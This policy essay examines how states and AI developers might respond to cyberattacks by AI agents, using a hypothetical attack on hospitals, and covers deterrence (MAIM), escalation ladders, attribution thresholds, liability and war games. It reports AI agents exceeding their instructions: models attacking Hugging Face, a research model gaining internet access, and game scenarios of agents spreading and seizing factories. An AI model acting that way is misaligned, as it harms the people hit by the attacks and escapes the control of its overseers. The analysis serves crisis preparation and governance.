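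The steps begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that is not enough, the state openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons. After that it might bomb the data centre, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is probably unnecessary. As a last resort it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. They argue that fear of such attacks would discourage every state from racing for dominance.

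Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival's project will become. A nuclear power whose data centres had been bombed might retaliate. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the guess could be wrong. Spies can count chips and watch power lines, but they could miss an important advance that comes from a better algorithm, or see a threat where there is none.

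Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states can learn a great deal about large AI projects through espionage, and that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear lines. They propose drawing the line at AI that does AI research without people. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities and agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war.

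The reply on espionage is reasonable for a project that needs huge data centres and thousands of staff. The reply on lines is weaker, because by late 2026 AI was already doing a growing share of the leading developers' research. A rival would have to decide when to attack during a gradual increase, and Schelling's test suggests two governments would rarely choose the same point.

MAIM makes ordinary incidents harder to handle even if nobody carries out the threatened sabotage. Suppose B disables servers in A to protect its patients. If A already expects sabotage, it may conclude that B is using the hospitals as an excuse to cripple A's AI industry. B should give A a list of the servers it intends to disable before acting, and avoid any machine that is training a model.

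### One ladder for developers and governments

Neither the European toolbox nor Feakin's guide includes developers, although they can do some things faster than any government and with less offence. The ladder below lists developers' steps beside those of governments. The second column gives the condition that must be met before a government or developer uses each rung. Even when the condition is met, a government may always choose a lower rung.

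| Rung | Opens when | Developer's steps | Governments' steps | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the harm | An AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm | Halt the agents; save the logs and send a hash of them | Warn each other; block the hostile traffic | Yes |
| 2. Find out | There is confirmed harm abroad | Revoke the operator's access; hand over the relevant logs | Demand an explanation; summon the ambassador; open a criminal inquiry | Yes, except handing over logs |
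| 3. Restrict | People have died or essential services have failed | Withdraw the model from all customers until it is safe | Expel diplomats; suspend voluntary cooperation | Mostly |
| 4. Impose costs | The other state is responsible and refuses to make amends | Pay compensation, if the developer was at fault | Freeze state assets; suspend treaty obligations | Freezes, yes; lost trade, no |
| 5. Disable | Grave harm is continuing and the other side cannot or will not stop it | Help to identify the right machines | Disable the attacking servers by a cyber operation | Partly |
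| **Firebreak** | | | **Physical destruction or deliberate killing** | |
| 6. Use force | The state has suffered an armed attack | None | Strike the source of the attack | No |

Steps that governments take from rung 4 upwards need legal justification under the rules on countermeasures, necessity and self-defence. Rung 5 depends more on urgency than on blame, so a government might reach it in the third hour without ever using rung 4. Letting governments skip a rung is untidy, but it is better than requiring ministers to freeze a rival's bank accounts before they are allowed to protect patients.

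The developer's most useful steps are at the bottom of the severity scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside for two days because nobody at OpenAI realised what they were doing. Such a system could have stopped them in less than a minute once someone ordered a halt, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice them sooner.

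Other developers may have less control. If a customer is running the agents, the developer must work out which account to stop. If the operator has downloaded an open-weight model, only the operator or the cloud company can halt the agents. An escalation ladder should therefore name the cloud company as the second party to call.

Halting a model can do harm too. Shutting it down for everyone may be the quickest way to stop an attack, but hospitals in B may use the same model to read scans, so the order to halt it should be as narrow as the developer can make it. A nervous company might revoke access for all of B to protect itself, but that would look to B like a second attack.

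"Reversible" in the table means that the party can undo the direct effect, for example by restarting a model, restoring an account or readmitting a diplomat. It can't take back logs once a rival has read them, which is another reason to have an independent team check them. Precedents are also hard to reverse. B could restart the servers it had disabled in A within hours, but every government would know that a state had shut down machines in another country over an AI incident. Kahn's warning about broken conventions applies here and is one reason to put rung 5 so close to the firebreak.

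De-escalation is a separate problem because, as Kahn noted, one side can start a quarrel alone, but it usually takes two to make an agreement. Each step should therefore come with a condition for ending it. If the announcement is "We are suspending scientific exchanges until A gives us the operator's name," A knows what it can do to end the suspension. Without that condition, A has to guess, and may respond in kind in the meantime.

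### Where the hospital case belongs

Three people died and 40 hospitals failed, so the harm is severe enough to permit a rung 3 response. Rung 4 would also require proof that A's state was responsible and had refused to make amends. Nothing known on the first day justifies crossing the firebreak.

During the attack, both sides should be on rung 1. At 05:00, A wrote that the cloud company would need until 06:30 to cut off the agents. If the developer had a halt system as fast as OpenAI's and could recognise the agents' sessions, it could stop them at about 05:01. Those nearly 90 minutes would matter more to patients waiting in emergency rooms than anything B's foreign ministry could do that day. B's cyber command should prepare for rung 5 but hold back as long as A keeps its promises.

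On the first afternoon, B moves to rung 2. It summons A's ambassador and asks for the operator's account details and the logs. The developer revokes the account. A's government could help by ordering the developer to cooperate, so the company would not have to decide alone whether to give evidence to a foreign power.

B's cabinet will then face pressure to act visibly. If B expels diplomats on the second day, after A has stopped the agents and opened the logs, A will think B is punishing it for helping. A better use of rung 3 is to suspend one programme that A values, such as a joint research fund, and announce that it will resume when A identifies the operator. B should keep the incident channel and the engineers' contacts open. If the logs show that the developer was careless, a prompt offer of compensation to the three families and the hospitals would also give B's ministers something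 to announce.

If A refuses to hand over anything, B can expel diplomats on the third day and publish its reasons. A would find it harder to call this response an overreaction because B had asked first.

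## Choosing a response when the culprit is uncertain

B can block traffic, ask for logs and summon an ambassador without knowing who ordered the attack on its hospitals. Before punishing A's government, B's ministers have to decide how sure they need to be that it was responsible. A simple calculation helps, and they would do better to agree on it before an attack happens.

### How sure is sure enough

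Let *p* be the probability that A's government is guilty. Let *b* be what B gains by responding to a guilty government, such as a smaller chance of another attack. Let *c* be what B loses by punishing an innocent one, which includes the reparation B would owe, the risk that A hits back, and the real culprit going free.

If B acts, it gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 – *p*, so it can expect *pb* – (1 – *p*)*c*. Doing nothing counts as zero. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if *pb* is greater than (1 – *p*)*c*, which is the same as:

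*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Only the ratio of *c* to *b* matters, so B can set *b* at 1 for each option and measure the harm of a mistake against it. Suppose a punitive cyberattack that wrecks A's government networks would do three times as much harm if A is innocent as good if A is guilty. Then *c* is 3, and B needs a *p* above 0.75. Suspending a joint research fund is easy to undo, so its *c* may be only 0.5, and B would need a *p* above 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

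B's analysts put *p* at 0.40 after the first evidence, which is enough for the suspension and far too little for the strike. The minister who distrusted A from the start put it at 0.70. Both figures lie between 0.33 and 0.75, so the two can go on disagreeing about A and still agree on what to do. That changes once B has logs it trusts:

| Evidence | Analysts' *p* | Minister's *p* | What the rule supports |
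|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and model only | 0.40 | 0.70 | Both would suspend the fund |
| Trusted logs with no human order | 0.21 | 0.48 | Only the minister would suspend it |
| Trusted logs with a human order | 0.52 | 0.79 | Both would suspend it; the minister would also strike |

Even if the logs contain an order to attack the hospitals, the analysts are well short of 0.75, because a criminal or a third state could also have given that order. To justify a strike, the analysts would need evidence of who gave it.

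The values of *b* and *c* are as much a matter of judgement as *p*. The rule also doesn't replace the law. A destructive strike made purely as punishment would be unlawful even if *p* were 0.99. The rule is most useful for choosing among lawful steps, and for making a minister who wants a harsh step say how bad a mistake would be.

### Punishing in proportion to the doubt

The arithmetic does not support reducing a punishment in proportion to doubt about the culprit, even though doing so sounds moderate. A cabinet that is 40 per cent sure, for example, may be tempted to impose 40 per cent of the punishment. Feakin comes close to this when he suggests that a government with weak attribution may choose a less valuable target.

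The size of a response does not change whether it is worth making. At a *p* of 0.40, B can expect to lose 1.4 from the full strike (0.4 – 0.6 × 3). A strike 40 per cent as large reduces the expected loss to 0.56, but doing nothing would avoid it entirely. At a *p* of 0.90, the full strike has an expected gain of 0.6, and a smaller strike would reduce that gain.

A smaller strike still wrongs A if A is innocent. In six out of ten such crises, B would be punishing a government that had done nothing, and that government would see an unprovoked attack rather than a response scaled down for uncertainty. Some of the harm from a mistaken strike, such as the insult, the precedent and the breach of law, also stays the same however small the strike is. If one of the three units of *c* is fixed in this way, a strike at 40 per cent brings a benefit of 0.4 and a possible harm of 1.8. B would then need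 a *p* above about 0.82 to justify it, compared with 0.75 for the full strike.

If A is guilty, it receives only 40 per cent of the full penalty. If the attack was worth half the full penalty to A, it still comes out better off. It can also reduce the penalty further by hiding its involvement better next time.

The cut-off rule lets a guilty A escape the strike at 0.40, which is a real weakness. But B at least gives up nothing to be lenient, and it keeps the full penalty for cases in which it is nearly sure. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a smaller response. A smaller response makes sense when its benefits are greater relative to its drawbacks, as with the research fund, and it can also make sense if the first small amount of punishment achieves most of the benefit.

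### When attackers know the rule

So far *p* has come from the investigators, but attackers can influence it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, one of whom may get a chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal that may suggest an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender retaliates if *p* is above a cut-off equivalent to *c*/(*b* + *c*), though the paper uses different notation.

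When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it becomes the natural suspect after every incident. All the others then have less to fear, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticise an American strategy that concentrates on China and Russia. If that strategy emboldens other attackers, China's and Russia's own attacks become harder to identify.

Better detection can make matters worse. In one example, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. It sometimes mistakes a Saudi attack for an Israeli one, but never the reverse. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases. Israel attacks on 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half.

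Now Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure who is behind the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that Israel is behind the attacks that look Israeli also falls below 75 per cent. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity.

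A government could make itself worse off by buying monitors that detect every stray AI agent but don't help identify who is running it. In the model, detecting more attacks always helps if the defender can correctly identify the culprits in the new cases. Reducing false alarms also always helps. For AI incidents, this suggests paying for reliable records at cloud companies and developers before paying for more monitors.

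Even clearer evidence can make attacks more likely. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. If an attack contains the code, the analysts know North Korea is responsible. But when an attack without the code comes from a North Korean server, they are more inclined to think it a false alarm, so they retaliate less. In the paper's numerical example, this raises the probability that North Korea attacks from a quarter to a third. If A's developer began marking its agents' traffic with a signature, B's analysts could likewise give too much weight to a missing signature.

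The paper also warns that a defender who acquires a weaker weapon may use it where it would otherwise have used a stronger one, and that attackers will know this. Suppose the strike on A's networks would be worth four times as much to B, against a guilty A, as suspending the fund, and B can do only one of the two. B would then strike only if *p* were above 0.79, whereas without the option of suspending the fund it would have struck above 0.75. An attacker who expects B to be 77 per cent sure therefore has less to fear. In return, B can respond when *p* is between 0.33 and 0.75, where it previously had no response. On these numbers the trade is worthwhile, but a government with only mild options shouldn't expect to deter much.

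If the defender can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, every attacker attacks less. It should promise to retaliate more readily after some kinds of evidence, though perhaps less readily after ambiguous evidence, because a doubtful signal is more likely to be a false alarm once attackers are more cautious. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) advise Washington to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back otherwise.

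In the model, every attack is deliberate. Retaliation cannot deter AI agents that have exceeded their instructions, although fear of it may persuade governments to supervise the companies that deploy them. If the hospital attack was an accident, much of the benefit *b* disappears, because nobody made a decision that retaliation could deter.

### When it makes sense to say nothing

A victim also has to decide whether to accuse anyone in public. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) analyses this decision as a "blame game" in which the attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame and the victim may not know whether it is. Blaming an attacker who isn't vulnerable makes the victim look weak. Syria did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building, and Japan did not directly accuse China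 of cutting off rare earths to make Japan release a fishing captain. In both cases the victim probably knew who was responsible and had no good way to respond, so keeping quiet was rational.

In this game, a victim that does nothing loses *n*, which can represent public anger. If the victim is unsure, this lowers the cut-off to (*c* – *n*)/(*b* + *c*). Edwards and colleagues use the formula for the probability that an attacker is vulnerable, but it works equally well for the probability of guilt. With a *b* of 1 and a *c* of 3, an *n* above 1.4 would bring the cut-off for B's strike below 0.40. Enough public anger could therefore make it look reasonable to attack a government that is probably innocent.

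B's ministers can lower *n* without hurting anybody by publishing what they have asked A for, visiting the hospitals and paying for repairs. Edwards and colleagues also find that a victim gains surprisingly little from better attribution if the attacker has nothing to fear. But a large gap between two rivals' abilities to identify an attacker is dangerous, because the one that cannot tell who is attacking it may decide to strike first.

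### Attacks just below the threshold

Even if two governments agree on this arithmetic, their framework can fail because some attackers will have read it. If B announces that it will retaliate for any attack costing more than 60 million dollars, an attacker can do 50 million dollars of damage every month without triggering retaliation.

Diaz describes this method in physical sabotage, where attackers keep each incident too minor to provoke a response and make it look like crime or bad luck. Two research organisations have documented 151 confirmed cases of industrial sabotage directed by Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. AI could make the cyber version easier to carry out. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that these agents will reduce the labour that cyberattacks require and so intensify competition between states, although states will still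 want to avoid undue escalation.

One remedy is to add up related incidents and respond to the total. Another is to keep the threshold vague, as NATO does by making each case a political decision. Critics think vagueness encourages attackers. In a letter quoted by Baliga and colleagues, a bipartisan group of American senators complained that the lack of "clearly articulated consequences" had been an open invitation to foreign adversaries. A vague threshold is also easier to cross by mistake, and a timid cabinet can always decide that nobody has crossed it. But a clear threshold can force a government to choose between a response it now thinks unwise and backing down publicly.

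How clear a threshold should be probably depends on its purpose. The threshold for warning another government should be clear, because a duty officer has to apply it at night and a needless warning does little harm. The threshold for punishment should be clear about the kind of target but vague about the amount of damage. If B says "We will answer attacks on hospitals," an attacker can't count on disabling even one without a response, and B can still choose what that response is.

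### Provocateurs, deadlines and secrets

A third party that wants two rivals to fight can attack one of them and plant evidence that implicates the other. If the victim accuses its innocent rival, the rival then considers itself the injured party and may attack in turn. The same can happen after an accident if the victim blames its rival.

Something similar happened in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The Defense Department discovered intruders in its networks, and the attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators first blamed Iraq and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

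In the model, the best countries to impersonate are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to recognise, because everybody readily believes they are guilty. B should therefore be especially careful when the evidence points to its usual suspect. The most practical remedy is for B to put the evidence to the accused government over the incident channel before punishing it. Provocateurs who know that B always does this have less to gain by framing A.

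Ministers may also have to respond before investigators know who was responsible. In April 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate claimed to have taken the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and posted material supporting Islamic State on the station's social media accounts. Two months later, Feakin notes, French media reported that Russian state hackers were probably responsible, so a response against the Cyber Caliphate in the first week would probably have hit the wrong target.

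Waiting can do just as much harm. In 2023 a ship's dragging anchor cut the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and the suspected vessel, which was Chinese-flagged, reached Russian waters before anyone stopped it. Diaz blames the lack of an agreed response, since there were enough ships to catch the vessel.

Diaz proposes deciding in advance how strong the attribution must be for each response, and making early steps reversible where possible. Circumstantial signs are enough to start collecting intelligence. Sanctions and expulsions need a high-confidence assessment that a state acted deliberately, though not proof that would satisfy a court. A government could add an expiry date, so that a suspension ends after 30 days unless new evidence has raised *p*. Otherwise a temporary measure against an innocent country may last for years because no minister wants to take responsibility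 for lifting it.

Even when B is sure, it may be unable to say why. After the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts doubted the accusation until the FBI produced more evidence. If B's best proof is an intercepted conversation, B may lose the source by publishing it. If B keeps it secret, its allies will have a much lower *p* than B and may regard a justified response as aggression.

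Governments can prepare for this by sorting intelligence into tiers by sensitivity, with rules for releasing the less sensitive tiers quickly. Diaz cites the disclosures before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as a model. If all the convincing evidence is in the most secret tier, this won't help, and B should prefer measures it can take alone and defend with the evidence it has already published.

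### Automated defences that reply first

None of these remedies works if a machine responds before any official knows there is a question about who is responsible. Some defences have to be that fast. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of a power grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures. It also points out that international cyber norms assume human intent behind actions.

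Governments want speed in attack as well. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the American cyber strategy of March 2026, which promises to adopt AI agents that can scale up network "defense and disruption". The decision rule requires a much higher *p* for disruption than for defense. When B isolates its own substation, an innocent foreigner loses almost nothing, and if *c* is 0.01, B needs to be only 1 per cent sure. Disrupting a server abroad may shut down somebody else's hospital. Yet in the first second of an attack, a machine has little more to go on than the address the traffic came from.

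In the hospital case, suppose B's defensive agents had struck the servers in A as soon as the attack began. A's hospitals may use some of those servers, and A's defences might have struck back automatically. By the time B's duty officer wrote the first message at 04:10, each country would have had a real grievance against the other.

The best remedy is to let automated defences act freely inside their own networks and require a person to approve anything that affects a foreign machine. That person could be a military commander rather than a minister. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States has already delegated many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command. A commander would respond more slowly than software, but could consider whether the targeted servers might belong to a hospital.

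### "The AI did it"

After the accidents of 2026, a government that ordered an attack can plausibly blame a runaway AI agent, and B has no quick way to disprove this. If B forgives every accident, deliberate attackers will claim that their attacks were accidents, but if it forgives none, companies will have less reason to admit it when their agents escape.

The excuse still works under laws that depend on fault. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, the lab's co-director, thinks a criminal case over the attack by OpenAI's models would probably fail, because prosecutors would have to show that the company was at least reckless. Judging states by the foreseeable effects of their systems, as International Law Blog recommends, would weaken the excuse, but states could still argue about what anyone could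 have foreseen.

Strict liability would go further, making whoever is responsible for a dangerous thing pay for the harm it causes, even if they did nothing wrong. States have accepted this for spacecraft. Under the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. "Launching state" covers a state that launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the territory. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

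If a similar rule covered AI models, A's government would have to pay for the hospital attack whether or not it had ordered the attack. B would need to prove only which model the agents ran on, and it might be 95 per cent sure of that while only 40 per cent sure that A's government was guilty. If A's government said the AI had acted on its own, it would be admitting that it owed money. A would also have a strong reason to make its developers contain their agents.

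Israel tried a similar approach in 2008. After Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for every attack from there. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually restrained Islamic Jihad, the smaller group. The threat depended on Hamas's ability to do this.

That condition is a serious problem for AI. *Closing the Liability Loophole* objects to the space treaty because a launching state must pay even if a third party hijacks its satellite, while the hijacker escapes liability. The law of piracy is fairer, since a state is not responsible for a hijacked boat. Agents are much easier to misuse than satellites. A third state that wanted to hurt state A could rent A's model, attack state B and leave A to pay for the damage. If the model were open-weight, A could not even cut off the user's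 access. China, whose developers release most of their models with open weights, would have good reason to refuse such a treaty.

A rich government might also consider 60 million dollars a reasonable fee for disabling a rival's hospitals. If identifying the model is enough to create a debt, A's government and the developer both have a reason to hide the logs that B most needs.

Developers and governments could pay into a common fund to spread some of this risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines such funds alongside strict liability and "channelling", which directs all claims to one party, as nuclear liability law directs them to a plant's operator. Insurance could compensate victims before anyone settles which company in a chain was at fault. But Tran proposes no specific institution, because rivalry between states makes binding agreement difficult. Past cyberattacks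 support that pessimism. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven operations that governments or researchers had attributed to states, and found fairly strong technical attribution but almost no compensation. One of them, the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, caused an estimated 10 billion dollars of damage in 65 countries.

A milder alternative would hold a state responsible only if it failed in a duty to prevent the harm. Verfassungsblog (2024) suggests such a duty for autonomous systems that go rogue. This rule would spare a careful government whose model someone else misused, and more states might accept it. But it would bring back the argument about fault, and A would again say that it had done all it could.

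Strict liability seems worth having where a model can actually be controlled. It could cover models that a developer runs on its own servers or lets customers use through accounts, and exclude copies that anybody can download. The fund should pay quickly and recover the money from the operator if investigators find one. Payment should not count as an admission of guilt, and it should not protect A from a further response if evidence later shows that its government gave the order.

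In the hospital case, the three families and the 40 hospitals could then receive money within weeks, while B's analysts' estimate was still 0.40. If the agents turned out to be running on a downloaded copy, the fund would owe nothing under this rule, and B would return to asking A for help finding whoever had started them.

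## Testing the framework in war games

Ministers may forget advice about cut-offs and response ladders once patients start dying. Real crises of this kind are rare, and governments keep their discussions secret, so researchers study invented crises. In a war game, people play the leaders of a country, hear about a crisis in stages and decide what to do.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who has run many of these games, told The Record that hers are more like a National Security Council sitting around a table than miniature tanks on a map. She divides people into groups of four to six and asks them to take roles such as head of state.

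### From a game to an experiment

A single game can show a government what it has forgotten to prepare, but not why the players decided as they did. If a team bombs its rival, the reason could be the scenario or one persuasive player. To find out, researchers give the same crisis to many teams, assign the teams to groups at random, and change one condition between the groups. This spreads persuasive players fairly evenly, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from that condition.

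Survey experiments apply the same method to individuals, who each read a short account of an attack and choose a response. Researchers can reach thousands of people this way, but respondents decide without colleagues to argue with them.

A war game can also record what players planned to do before they saw a threat. In a real crisis, if a government receives a threat and then doesn't attack, outsiders can't tell whether the threat worked or the government never meant to attack. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game called Tantalus, in which players choose an action, see any threats from their rivals and may then change their minds. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats worked about as well against planned cyber operations as against planned conventional attacks. But players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyber operation,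 as though they thought it inevitable.

This gives B some reason to announce in advance that it will answer deliberate attacks on hospitals.

### Cyber weapons in a nuclear crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested whether weaknesses in the computer systems that control nuclear weapons would tempt leaders to use those weapons first. The study divided 580 people into 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In one scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region. In a second, the neighbour invades and is considering a nuclear strike.

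Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command and stop it launching. Some learned that the neighbour had an exploit against them. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, and each team wrote a plan using a list of sixteen possible actions.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
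|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

In the game, many players on teams with only a vulnerability said it made them more careful about nuclear weapons, although much of the earlier literature predicted that vulnerable states would strike first out of fear. The teams with an exploit took the greatest risks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its nuclear command.

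The figures for nuclear use depend on very few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent of one group would be roughly six teams. The result for nuclear alerts is less dramatic but involves more teams.

Players also trusted the exploit too much. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, with the same doubts about how long the effect would last, but players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. When B's cyber command offers to disable the servers in A at 05:15, ministers may be just as trusting. They should ask what else runs on those servers and what B will do if the operation fails.

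Some vulnerable teams let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that hackers could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command system alone. Under that order, a stray AI agent that disabled the system by accident could have started a nuclear war.

### When players hold back

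Most games suggest that cyber operations do little to make a crisis more violent. In *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (2022), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer analyse a crisis game that more than 500 people played over two years. Before war broke out, players mostly used cyber operations alongside diplomacy to shape the public story. Once the fighting had grown, they used them to support military operations.

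Schneider had already seen similar restraint among more experienced players. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* describes her analysis of games at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes, and worried that such operations would make nuclear war more likely.

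This seems to conflict with the popularity of the exploit, but the researchers had deliberately made it more powerful than a real one would probably be. Players seem to hold back from cyber operations that might achieve little, but not from one that seems likely to disarm an invader. If AI agents make powerful operations easier to carry out, the older games will be a poor guide.

For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed about 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel, asking them to advise one of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether the list of responses included cyber operations.

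| Recommended strategy | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 39% | 51% | 47% |
| Respond proportionally | 51% | 33% | 47% |
| Escalate | 10% | 16% | 6% |

Few people in any country wanted to escalate, and whether the crisis involved cyber operations made little difference outside Russia. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations give governments a way out of a crisis. For example, among people who wanted a proportional response, 243 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 158 when they did.

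However, the number choosing sanctions against individuals fell just as sharply, from 245 to 155. Adding options to a list draws people away from most of the others, peaceful or not. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses also object that the study was not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. Respondents gave their advice once and nobody responded to it, whereas conflicts escalate through a series of responses.

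### What the public would support

B's ministers also have to consider what voters will accept. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) describes a survey that separates the method of an attack from the harm it does. The survey used nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, pairing each of three methods (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each of three harms (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

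She and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University found that Americans are less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that many of the roughly 1,000 people they surveyed would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an air strike.

People are less restrained when an attack causes deaths. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found support for retaliation when a cyberattack killed people. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour retaliation in kind. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), people in this experiment chose harsher responses as the harm grew, and billions of dollars in economic damage could provoke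 them as much as deaths did.

But *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. The study also varied how certain the government was about the attacker and how long the attack had gone unnoticed. Doubt and delay reduced support more than anything else, including for physical attacks. People may therefore be more forgiving of hackers than of bombers partly because they expect to be less sure who the hackers are.

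These experiments had different results on how much the size of the harm matters, so B can't predict public support for retaliation from the number of deaths alone. Support would be higher because the hospital attack killed people and B noticed it at once, but doubt about who was responsible would lower it.

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, tried to measure how much certainty the public requires before supporting retaliation. They asked 2,025 Americans to choose between scenarios, such as one in which intelligence agencies were 70 per cent sure that China was responsible and another in which they were 40 per cent sure that it was Britain. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* reports that the threshold was about 60 per cent but depended on the suspect. People gave the benefit of the doubt to allies more often than to rivals.

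In the earlier calculation, B needed to be about 33 per cent sure that A's government was guilty to suspend a research fund, and 75 per cent sure to carry out a punitive cyberattack. A public that applied a single threshold of 60 per cent to both might think the suspension came too early, yet want the cyberattack before B was sure enough to justify it. If A is a long-standing rival, the public will also demand less proof, which makes A easier to frame. Ministers could explain before any crisis why different responses need different levels of certainty.

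### Games about AI incidents

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations of disruption caused by advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the best-documented game, an unexplained cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The game takes two hours, and its second half is set a week later. By then, intelligence agencies have confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, and the agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

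The argument over who was responsible dominated the first half, but Smith and colleagues describe several other problems that stalled the players. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but didn't know which ones those were, or whether the government could switch them off selectively. They had no detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk. In two of the four runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed. The question wasn't settled in either run.

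Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them to respond more aggressively. In A's first message in the hospital case, the promise to cut off the agents by 06:30 may calm B more than the statement that A's leadership ordered nothing, because the promise addresses B's fear of further attacks.

The players asked for ways to trace an agent's owner quickly and to tell an accident from an attack. They wanted backups for essential services such as health care, and communications that would still work if the AI had got into the telephone network. They also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could meet part of that request.

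RAND published results from another game in the series, about AI and biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the issues raised in the game pointed to a need for better biological surveillance and early warning, and for more intelligence on how dangerous capabilities spread. In both games, players found that they lacked information that someone would have had to start collecting long before the crisis.

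The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. The researchers report that races to build AI were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to align. These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and their expectations may have influenced what they noticed.

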